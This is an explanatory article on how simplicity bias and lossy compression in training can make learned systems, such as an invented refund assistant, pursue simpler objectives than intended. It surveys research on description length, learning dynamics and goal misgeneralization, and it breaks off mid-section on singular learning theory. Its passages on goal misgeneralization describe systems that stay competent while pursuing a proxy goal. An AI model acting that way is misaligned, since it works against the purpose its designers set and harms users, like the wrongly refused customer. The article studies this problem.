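# How lossy compression and simplicity bias can lead learned systems to simpler objectives than intended

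## What do lossy compression, simplicity and an apparent objective mean?

To train a machine-learning system, engineers supply examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure searches for a rule that scores well. Usually many rules would score well, and training tends to find ones that are short to write down, smooth or quick to learn. This mostly helps, because a rule that ignores accidental details of the examples works better on new cases. It causes trouble when the designers intended a longer rule and a shorter one fits the examples nearly as well. The system may then learn the shorter rule, and under new conditions it can behave as though they had built it for a different purpose.

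The terms for compression come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, and the terms for objectives come from AI safety research.

### Training, and an invented refund assistant

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large formulas whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are "weights" on the connections between the network's units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines training in its glossary as the process that repeatedly adjusts those weights on the basis of examples. The adjustments are guided by the loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones and low when they are close. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. The designers' intentions affect the parameters only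 through the loss, the examples and the design of the network.

In an invented example, a shop wants an assistant to read customers' messages and pay refunds when items are faulty. Its training examples are old messages that a clerk marked "pay" or "refuse" after examining each returned item. Nearly every customer with a faulty item wrote the word "broken", and hardly anybody else did. Two rules therefore account for the clerk's decisions. One is to pay when the item is faulty, and the other is to pay when the message contains "broken". The word rule gets a few of the old cases wrong, but it is far easier to learn because it only requires searching for one word. Faults include leaks, dead batteries and split seams, and customers describe them in many ways.

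| Message | Pay when the item is faulty | Pay when the message contains "broken" |
|---|---|---|
| "The kettle arrived broken and won't switch on." | Pay | Pay |
| "The zip came apart the first time I wore this jacket." | Pay | Refuse |
| "My old lamp is broken, so I bought this one, but I don't like the colour." | Refuse | Pay |

The training distribution determines which messages appear in the examples, how often, and with which answers. Here it consists almost entirely of messages on which the two rules agree, like the one about the kettle. If the shop starts selling clothes, messages like the one about the zip become common, since customers rarely call a jacket "broken". This is a distribution shift, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines as a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs in training and the one the model is later used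 on. A model with the lowest possible average loss under the old distribution may do badly under the new one.

The risk from a shift depends on how often the competing rules call for different behaviour before and after it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes this for simulated environments. It defines α as the share of training situations in which the true goal and a stand-in for it call for different behaviour, and β as the larger share in deployment. A system is most at risk of learning the stand-in when α is close to zero, and the mistake matters most when β is close to one. In the shop example, α is tiny, and branching out into clothes has raised β.

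The shop cannot tell from a low loss alone which rule its system has learned. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general problem, in which two settings of the parameters can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, which is a learning procedure's tendency to favour one pattern over another when the data don't decide between them.

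### Lossless and lossy compression

Compressing something means storing it in fewer bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Lossless compression exploits repetition and allows the original to be recovered exactly. For example, if a drawing contains four hundred identical blue pixels in a row, a file can record "blue, 400 times". Photographs rarely contain such runs, and the JPEG format uses lossy compression, which permanently discards some of the information. It leaves out colour variations too subtle for most eyes to notice, and the resulting file is typically about a tenth of the original size.

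Rate-distortion theory, Shannon's treatment of lossy compression, describes the tradeoff between the number of bits kept, called the rate, and the error accepted, called the distortion. For a given source and a limit D on the average distortion, R(D) is the smallest possible rate. R(D) falls as D rises, since fewer bits are needed when more error is allowed.

What lossy compression discards depends largely on what counts as error. JPEG works well for landscapes and faces but smudges small print, because it saves bits by discarding detail from the sharp edges that make text legible. As Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning is Forgetting*, "Compression is inherently opinionated". In a learned system, the loss largely serves as the distortion measure, so the system can drop detail that doesn't help lower the loss, even if the designers would have missed it.

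Large language models have to discard much of the information in their training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of symbols, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can reproduce only what it has stored. Capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. They also describe a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits each, those parameters would hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text. This estimate applies a figure from small models to a much larger one, and a good lossless compressor would shrink ordinary text considerably because it is repetitive, but neither point comes close to explaining such a large difference. On real text, Morris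 and colleagues found that models memorize particular examples until their capacity fills up, then begin to replace that memory with general, reusable patterns.

### Inputs, rules and finished models

Writers on AI apply the word "compression" to three different objects, and a claim about one of them need not hold for the others.

One is the input as the system represents it. The refund assistant's network turns each message into lists of numbers, which may keep the customer's complaint but lose the spelling mistakes and the greeting. Conklin and colleagues mean compression of the input when they argue that language-model training is lossy compression, in which the model comes to retain only the information relevant to its objective. They measure rate as the amount of information the internal representation carries about the input. They take this measure from the information bottleneck, a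 branch of rate-distortion theory in which the bits worth keeping are those that help predict a chosen target.

Another is the rule held in the weights. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) define a model's complexity as the amount of information about the training data that its parameters encode. They point out that this amount cannot be determined from the loss, because a network can reach a given loss either by memorizing its examples, which uses a large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few of them.

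A system can compress its input heavily and still learn a complex rule. Suppose each message to the shop carried an order number, and the assistant learned a table of which order numbers the clerk had approved. The assistant would keep only the order number from each message and ignore every word of the complaint. But its rule would be very large, because the table would need an entry for each order. The rule would also be useless for the next customer, whose order number would not be in the table.

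The last object is the finished model, which engineers shrink to make it run faster or fit on a smaller machine. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compare the three main methods. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Quantization keeps the parameters but stores each with fewer digits. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to match the outputs or internal representations of a larger "teacher". Engineers also combine these methods, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the order matters, because each step can change which functions the model can express. Distillation differs somewhat from the other two because it involves fresh training, so any bias of the training procedure toward simple rules can affect the result a second time.

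How much a finished model can be shrunk is some evidence about the size of the rule inside it, though it does not identify the rule. Urdshals and colleagues reasoned that a network that uses few of its weights should withstand heavy shrinking before its loss rises past a fixed tolerance. They tested this on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that models with higher estimated complexity tended to withstand less shrinking.

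A "compression setting" is anything that determines how much detail a system gives up for a shorter description, such as the quality slider in a photo editor. In machine learning, these settings include the number of parameters in a network, any penalty for complexity during training, the share of weights that engineers prune afterwards, and the number of bits they use to store each remaining weight. These are separate controls. A 4-bit version of the refund assistant and a version trained from the start with half the parameters are both "more compressed" than the original, but we have no reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

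### Description length and simplicity bias

The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to state it. It is often more useful to count the bits needed for both the rule and the data it leaves unexplained. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as the search for the shortest two-part message. The first part describes the model, and the second contains whatever else a recipient would need to reconstruct the correct answers in the training set. Answers that the model predicts confidently and correctly add almost nothing to the second part, while answers to which it gives low probability add many bits. For example, a straight line fitted to scattered points takes two numbers to state but leaves a small deviation to record at every point. A curve that passes through all the points leaves no deviations, but it can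 take as many numbers to state as there are points.

The two-part message is lossless as a whole, because the rule "Pay when the message contains 'broken'" and the list of exceptions together reproduce every one of the clerk's decisions. If the shop uses the rule without the list, it has a lossy description of those decisions, which is shorter and approximately right. The longer rule about faults would shorten the whole message only if it saved more bits in the list of exceptions than it added to the rule.

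The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. "Faulty" is a short word in English because English speakers have already learned what it covers. A network that starts from random parameters must learn the concept from examples. A language model trained on a lot of text about leaking kettles may already have most of the concept, so the difference in length between the two rules could be small for that model. Marty and colleagues allow for this by defining description length relative to the learner, whose design can include prior knowledge of the task. The absolute version, called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. No procedure can compute it in general, so every practical measure of simplicity is a substitute for it.

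Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training procedure to find simpler functions among those that fit the data about equally well. It is one kind of inductive bias. Definitions differ slightly. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) locates the preference in networks even before training, while Marty and colleagues attribute it to learning algorithms. Researchers differ more in how they measure simplicity. They have called a network's function simple because it depends on only a few directions in the input, or because it separates categories with nearly straight boundaries, and a function can have one of these properties without the other. A finding that networks "prefer simple functions" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

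The bias steers networks away from memorizing noise, and nothing in its definition makes it a defect. It becomes a problem when the more complex solutions passed over are, in the words of *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), "potentially more robust". Marty and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of birds. Water birds mostly appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by checking the background, but it fails when a water bird is photographed on land. The background and the word "broken" are both shortcuts, which are easily learned cues that predict the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere.

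### Intended and apparent objectives

The intended objective is what the designers want the system to do or pursue. The apparent objective is the one that best explains the system's observed behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this the behavioural objective and define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method that infers from a system's behaviour the reward that the behaviour would maximize. They distinguish the behavioural objective from an objective that a system represents internally and uses to search among possible actions or outputs. A system may have no such internal objective. The refund assistant could be just a word detector that triggers payments, and its apparent objective would still be "pay people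 who write 'broken'".

The idea of an apparent objective can be applied too broadly. Hubinger and colleagues concede that even a bottle cap arguably has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and that knowing this isn't useful. An apparent objective is informative when it takes fewer words to state than the behaviour takes to list, and when it also predicts what the system will do next.

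In their example, as in the refund case, training cannot separate two objectives. An agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red, and is rewarded for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects.

An agent that skilfully pursued the red objects would show goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the objective it was trained on. An agent that blundered into walls would not count, because it would no longer be competent. Like Hubinger and colleagues with the behavioural objective, Shah and colleagues attribute goals based on behaviour, and they state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire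 to pursue it.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from goal misspecification, in which the designers write down an objective that is a poor proxy for what they want. The shop's clerk examined the items and marked every message correctly, so an assistant that refuses the customer with the split zip has misgeneralized from correct examples. If the clerk had skipped the inspections and approved any message containing "broken", the examples would have specified the wrong objective, and an assistant that learned them perfectly would still refuse her.

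## Why does training favour simple solutions?

The loss in the refund example penalizes only wrong decisions. It doesn't reward short rules, so any preference for the word "broken" over the idea of a faulty item has to come from the network's design, its starting weights or the way gradient descent moves through the possible settings. Researchers have two main explanations. The first is that a given simple function usually corresponds to far more parameter settings than a given complex one, so a search is more likely to land on it. The second is that gradient descent learns some patterns long before others.

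### Counting parameter settings

A simple refund assistant might have a single unit with two inputs, which record whether the message contains "broken" and whether it contains "late" (1 for yes, 0 for no). The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number, and pays if the total is above zero. If the two weights and the third number can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. With twelve of them the assistant refuses everybody, and with four it pays everybody. The other eleven settings each produce a different rule, such as "pay if the message contains 'broken'". No setting produces "pay if exactly one of the two words appears", because a single unit cannot compute it. A setting picked at random therefore has a 16 in 27 chance of producing an assistant that ignores the message.

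Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, made this argument for larger networks. They started from a bound in algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest descriptions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that randomly chosen parameters make the network compute the function f. K(f) is an approximate description length of f in bits, estimated from how far a standard compression method shrinks the list of the function's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network's design, or architecture, and are the same for every f. The constant a determines how fast the upper limit on P(f) falls with each extra bit, and b determines how high the limit starts. If a = 1 and b = 0, a function that takes 10 bits to describe has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. For a function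 that takes 30 bits, the limit is just under one in a billion.

We can derive such a bound by listing all the functions a network can compute, from most to least probable. A function with a probability of 1 in 1,000 must be among the first 1,000 on the list, since the probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Its position therefore takes about 10 bits to write down, and anybody who knows the architecture can rebuild the list and look the function up. So every probable function has a short description, which means a function without one must be improbable. The argument works only if the architecture is also short to describe, because a complex architecture could make a complex function probable.

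The bound sets only an upper limit, so a network that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not prove that any particular network is biased, so they measured the bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can combine in 128 ways, which allows 2^128 different functions. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. The common functions all had low complexity. A curve fitted to the counts implied that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, because the rarest functions are too improbable to show up in ten billion draws.

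This left open whether the bias explains why trained networks do well on new cases, because nobody had varied it while holding the rest of the network fixed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did so through the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its summed input before passing the result on. The most familiar activation function, ReLU, turns negative inputs into zero, while another, tanh, squashes every input into the range from −1 to 1. In deep tanh networks, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues used the same seven inputs with ten layers of 40 units, and varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8.

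The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any training set of this size perfectly, and choosing among them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with a spread of 1 did well when the target function was simple, and the function they found most often was simpler than the target. Networks with a spread of 8 usually found functions more complex than the target and made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

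The networks with a spread of 8 were still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with a description length of K bits grows as 2^K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. At a spread of 1, each function's probability falls roughly as 2^−K, which cancels that growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability fell only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), functions that needed 40 more bits would be, as a group, about a million times more likely to turn up. A random network can therefore be more likely to compute a complex function even when each simple function is more probable than each complex one.

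The training data then rules out most functions that make many errors. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of getting 64 random examples right. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this kind of probability by the probability of each level of complexity before training. The result closely matched the functions that networks reached through stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. Their calculation doesn't include gradient descent, so the match suggests that the architecture and the starting weights explain most of what happened in these small networks.

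They found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs, where a wider spread or more layers led to more errors on new images. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the argument there relies on their resemblance to the small system. They claim only to explain why large networks generalize at all, and suspect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the optimizer adds.

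### What gradient descent learns first

In many networks, gradient descent learns stronger patterns first. Suppose a network's response to a pattern depends on the product of two weights in different layers, and both weights start near zero. The push on each weight is proportional to the size of the other, so at first neither moves much. As the weights grow, they reinforce each other at a rate proportional to the pattern's strength in the data. The network therefore learns a pattern of strength 4 in about a quarter of the time it needs for a pattern of strength 1.

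During training, the loss therefore plateaus, drops when the network learns a pattern, and plateaus again until it learns the next. The plateaus lie near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but still decreases in some direction. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account from simple networks to those that process images and text.

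Researchers have described this simple-to-complex order in two ways. Spectral bias is the tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Distributional simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple statistics of the data before more complex ones. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts a small example in which a single unit learns to separate two groups of points. Its boundary depends first on each group's average position, then also on its spread, and only later on finer details of shape. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models change during training, warns that neither bias is simply a general form of the other, since spectral bias concerns the learned function and distributional bias concerns the data.

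Distributional bias also appears in transformers, the network design behind most language models. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied when a model begins to use relationships among many tokens, the words or word fragments into which it divides text. They built networks whose depth limits how many tokens can interact: two layers allow interactions among up to three tokens, and three layers allow up to five. They used these networks to generate imitations of a collection of Wikipedia articles, each limited to interactions among a certain number of tokens. They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing tokens in the real articles, and tested it on the imitations as it learned.

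For about the first 20 passes through the data, the transformer's loss was similar on all the imitations, which means it was relying on relationships that even the crudest one contained. By about 60 passes, its loss had stopped falling on the imitations with only low-order interactions but was still falling on the richest one. *A distributional simplicity bias* reports further tests with children's stories and with models that predict the next token. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that image generators that work by removing noise also learn pairwise relationships first.

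Simple patterns can also take less data and a smaller model to learn. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of sequences, some governed by pairs of neighbouring tokens and others by runs of four. The models learned the pair statistics even when few of the sequences used them. The four-token statistics took longer to learn as the mixture became more unbalanced, and the smallest model never learned them. But most evidence about large models in this area is correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that deliberately changing the training data would give stronger evidence but is usually too expensive at realistic scale.

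A pattern learned early may not dominate the finished model, because training can add to it or replace it. It matters most when it leaves little loss for later patterns to reduce. Once the refund assistant has learned to rely on the word "broken", only a few unusual messages still push it towards a better rule.

### Architecture, starting weights and optimizer

Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. The strongest evidence that it comes from the architecture is from untrained networks. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions that networks compute when their weights are random. ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine-wave activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and with the size of the weights. Residual connections, which add a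 layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. The number of units in a layer made no difference.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. With random weights, its output resembled white noise. Gradient descent could fit it to training data, but it was practically useless on new cases. So a neural network need not have a simplicity bias, but it does need some preference in order to generalise.

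A later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), describes an automated search for better activation functions. The search repeatedly adjusted a flexible curve and trained new networks with it, favouring curves that helped on data the networks had not seen. For classifying images, the new curves hardly improved on ReLU, and some came to resemble a smooth version of it already in wide use. When the networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a category, the new curves clearly helped by making the learned functions more complex. They also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees across 16 tabular datasets. For addition that wraps around like a clock, networks with a suitable curve learned about ten times faster. The choice of curve could also shift which of two competing cues a network used, though with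 enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the simpler one.

Starting weights also matter, as Mingard and colleagues showed by widening the spread of those weights. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for very small starting weights. As training leaves its starting point along the fastest route, a single direction dominates the weights in the deeper layers, so the network first learns something close to a one-pattern solution.

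Some experiments suggest that gradient descent is not essential for good generalization. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how Chiang and colleagues trained networks without gradients and reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD. But the choice of optimizer still changes what a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, for years the default optimizer in deep learning, on small networks separating artificial clusters of points. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. Adam also did better on datasets with misleading cues.

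The clearest evidence on optimizers concerns Muon, a newer method used by the developers of DeepSeek-V4. An ordinary gradient update changes a layer's weights much more in some directions than in others, and Muon evens out these changes. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyse a simplified version and show that it learns all patterns at the same speed. This version is fast because it avoids the plateaus, but it no longer learns patterns one by one. Weak patterns finish first because they have less far to grow.

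To study the downside of this, they trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences moved forward by one, two or three steps, or backward by one or three. The model trained with SGD then counted backward by two, which was not in the training data, nearly as well as it counted forward by two. The model trained with Muon did poorly at this, and seemed to have learned each step size more or less separately.

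In another test, every image of a handwritten digit also had one lit pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did. When the pixel was bright, SGD did worse than Muon because its bias favoured the pixel. The bias therefore helps when the intended pattern is stronger, which may be why *The Rich and the Simple* found an advantage for the less biased optimizer.

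All of these optimizer experiments used small networks. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train large models with plain SGD, because training becomes unstable. The best theory of gradual learning therefore describes an optimizer that large language models generally do not use. There is strong evidence that architecture and starting weights supply most of the bias in small networks, because Mingard and colleagues could vary the bias and predict the result. This does not show that the same is true of large models, and even a small network can learn different things from the same data when only the optimizer changes.

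### Measures that disagree

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. These are the main candidates:

| Measure | A solution is simple if... | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | a short program can compute it | No procedure can calculate it in general |
| Frequency | its output changes slowly as the input changes | It rates some short rules as complex |
| Parameter norm | its weights are small | The same function can have small or large weights |
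| Flatness | small changes to the weights barely raise the loss | Rescaling the weights changes it |
| Speed of learning | training finds it in few steps | It depends on the optimizer and the data |

These measures often agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several complexity measures tracked one another across their random functions, and Teney and colleagues found the same for frequency and compressibility. But measures that agree on typical random networks may still rank the two rules in a particular case differently.

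Parameter norm and flatness are imperfect measures of simplicity because they can change while the function a network computes stays the same. If a ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves every output the same, so the function's shortest program is also the same. But the sum of the squared weights rises from 2 to about 100, and the loss becomes 100 times as sharply curved in the direction of the outgoing weight. The local learning coefficient, a more careful measure related to flatness, avoids this problem in theory.

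A network can learn a longer function faster than a shorter one. Suppose it receives 100 inputs, each either +1 or −1. The product of the first three, x₁x₂x₃, is shorter to write down than x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. But the network can learn the longer function in stages, because x₁ alone predicts part of the answer and each further term adds only one new input. It can't learn the product this way, because knowing only one or two of the three inputs doesn't help predict the result.

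*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) calls the size of the largest necessary jump the "leap", which is 1 for the sum and 3 for the product. Its main conjecture is that learning time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the sum would take about 10,000 steps and the product about a million, even though the product is the shorter formula. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for certain functions and two-layer networks.

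Language provides a less artificial example. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A rule based on word order would move the first auxiliary verb, "is", and produce an ungrammatical sentence. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) discusses an analysis by Ahuja and colleagues, which concluded that rules based on sentence structure are simpler overall than rules based on word order. Yet models learn the word-order rule first, and not all training runs end up with the structural one.

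An optimizer designed to find flat solutions can still reduce simplicity bias in the order of learning. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that in transformers, one such optimizer, sharpness-aware minimization, learns strong and weak patterns more evenly than gradient descent does.

### Simple for which learner?

Description length depends on the language of the description, as the refund example showed. For shortest programs, changing the programming language alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits. This change hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can easily exceed the difference in length between two short rules. Architecture has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues count a function as simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, and what counts as a unit depends on the network's design.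 In an image network that scans one small filter across the whole picture, that filter counts as a single unit and can detect an edge anywhere, while a network without such filters needs separate units for different places.

If "simple" just means "whatever this network tends to learn", the claim that training favours simple solutions is circular and predicts nothing. The claim is testable only if researchers choose a measure of simplicity before they see what training produces. Mingard and colleagues did this when they measured complexity in random networks and used it to predict the results of training. Predicting that a system will learn an objective because it is short in English doesn't meet that standard, since the network doesn't encode objectives in English.

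*Position* raises the more basic doubt that networks may favour frequent patterns in the training data rather than simple ones. Frequent patterns may tend to be simple because of how nature works or how people collect data. The two explanations are hard to separate in the refund example, because the word "broken" is both easy to detect and present in nearly every approved message. The lit-pixel experiment comes closer to separating them. The rule "read the answer from the pixel's position" is equally short at any brightness, yet making the pixel brighter was enough to change SGD from the better optimizer to the worse one. *Sometimes I am a Tree* likewise attributes the choice between its two grammar rules to characteristics of the training data.

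## When does a simpler solution beat the intended one?

A system biased towards simple rules may still learn a more complex one, because the simpler rule often fits the training data slightly worse. Which rule it learns depends on how much simpler the simpler rule is, how much worse it fits, and how many examples there are. With few examples, the system tends to learn the simpler rule. As examples accumulate, that rule's extra errors add up, and beyond a crossover point the system learns the more complex, more accurate rule. Researchers have derived this tradeoff both by counting the bits in a description of the data and by measuring how much of the space of parameter settings each solution occupies.

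### Counting bits

Marty and colleagues start from the two-part message, which states a rule and then supplies whatever answers the rule fails to predict. On average, the part of the message's length that depends on the choice of rule is

L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and N is the number of training examples. D, the rule's excess, is the number of extra bits it needs per example compared with the best possible prediction. Some of the clerk's decisions can't be predicted from the message alone, but this adds the same number of bits for every rule, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

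Suppose the word rule in the refund example takes 200 bits to state and has an excess of 0.10 bits per message. The fault rule takes 1,200 bits and has an excess of 0.02 bits per message, because it still misreads a few odd messages.

| Training messages | Total for the word rule | Total for the fault rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 1,220 bits |
| 12,500 | 1,450 bits | 1,450 bits |
| 50,000 | 5,200 bits | 2,200 bits |

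The word rule uses 1,000 fewer bits at the start but 0.08 more bits on every message, so the two rules use the same total number of bits at 1,000 / 0.08 = 12,500 messages. An ideal compressor would use the word rule below that number and the fault rule above it.

The crossover moves if either rule's excess or the number of bits it needs changes. If the shop added enough messages about clothes to raise the word rule's excess to 0.52, the crossover would fall to 2,000 messages. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, an earlier round of training on broad data, helps by lowering L. If a model had already learned most of what counts as a fault, the fault rule might need only 200 extra bits, which would put the crossover at 2,500 messages.

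More data does not always help. If every training message about a faulty item contained the word "broken" and no other message did, the word rule would fit the data at least as well as the fault rule. It would then have the shorter total description no matter how many messages of the same kind were added.

### Measuring the length of a network's rule

The figures of 200 and 1,200 bits are invented, and it isn't obvious how to find the real ones. A network's weights may fill millions of bits even if the rule they implement is short. Marty and colleagues use prequential coding, which measures how quickly a network learns.

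Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same untrained network and the same customers' messages, but only the sender has the clerk's decisions. The sender transmits these one at a time. Before each one, both train the network on all the decisions sent so far. The sender then uses its prediction to encode the next decision, and the receiver uses the same prediction to decode it. The early decisions take many bits because the predictions are poor, but later ones take few as the predictions improve. At the end, the receiver has all the decisions and can train the final network without further information.

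The total number of bits covers both the decisions and the network. To find the network's share, we subtract the bits needed to encode the decisions if the final network had been available from the start. The difference is the area between the learning curve and its final level. For example, if the loss averages 0.8 bits above its final level for the first 100 messages and 0.3 bits above it for the next 400, and then reaches that level, the rule's description length is 80 + 120 = 200 bits.

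By this measure, a rule is simple if a particular network can learn it from few examples. Retraining after each new example would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained only at a series of dataset sizes, each much larger than the last.

Prequential coding also applies to models that learn from text in their context, without any change to their weights. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual next-token prediction loss is equivalent to a prequential code length. Lowering this loss therefore reduces both the model's errors and the complexity of the rule it infers from earlier tokens.

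### An experiment with coloured digits

To test the bit-counting theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The intended cue was the digit's shape, but they added two others, colour and a "watermark". They divided the images into two groups and coloured each digit red or green. Red went with the high digits in one group and the low digits in the other. The watermark was a pattern they could put in a column of pixels at the edge of the image, and it revealed the group to any network that had memorized the patterns.

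One version had no watermarks, and three quarters of its images belonged to the same group. Shape always gave the right answer, but colour did so only 75% of the time. A rule based on colour has an excess of about 0.81 bits per image, but a network can learn it from far fewer images. Networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on shape when trained on larger ones. The researchers measured reliance on each cue by shuffling it among the test images and recording how far accuracy fell.

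The predictions of the crossover came from separate networks, trained on images in which only one cue was informative. Prequential coding gave the description length of the rule each network learned. Partly trained networks were included because a rough reading of a digit's shape takes fewer bits than a precise one. Across changes in the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976, and the predicted dataset sizes were close to the observed ones. For instance, making the colour less reliable made the switch to shape happen earlier, because it raised the excess of the colour rule.

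This is good evidence that the formula captures what mattered in these networks, because the predictions came from networks that could use only one cue and were tested on networks that could use any of them. But both sets had the same small design, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Marty and colleagues kept the task small because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch, and nobody has made comparable predictions for a large language model.

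### When more data does harm

Another version of the experiment reversed the benefit of extra data. The two groups were now the same size, so colour alone could not predict the answer. The researchers also flipped 15% of the correct answers, which limited a rule based on shape to 85% accuracy. They chose the colours after the flips, so a network that identified the group from the watermark and then used the colour could get every answer right, including the flipped ones. This required memorizing 100 watermarks, 50 for each group.

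Networks trained on medium-sized datasets relied mostly on shape. With much more data, they relied on the watermark and colour instead. A larger set of watermarks delays this change because the set takes more bits to describe. The watermark rule is the most accurate in training, but it can fail on images from a new group with unfamiliar patterns.

The same thing could happen to the refund assistant. Suppose the messages include batch numbers, and a few bad batches caused many of the year's faults. A rule that combines the customer's complaint with a memorized list of bad batches might take 6,200 bits and have no excess. It would overtake the fault rule at 5,000 / 0.02 = 250,000 messages, but it would start making mistakes when next year's batches arrived. The shop would get the intended rule only if it trained on between 12,500 and 250,000 messages.

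Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect the intended rule. Doing this deliberately would be hard, because the shop would need to know how many bits it takes to encode rules it may never have thought of. There may also be no amount of data that protects the intended rule. If the list of bad batches were short enough for the combined rule to take only 1,400 bits, that rule would overtake the word rule at 12,000 messages, and the intended rule would never need the fewest bits overall.

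### Measuring volume

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar tradeoff from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can produce the same outputs. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for every setting (the prior) and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data. The updated probabilities form the posterior.

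The posterior probability of a region is the total probability of all the settings in it. A region can therefore be probable because its best setting fits the data very well, or because many of its settings fit fairly well.

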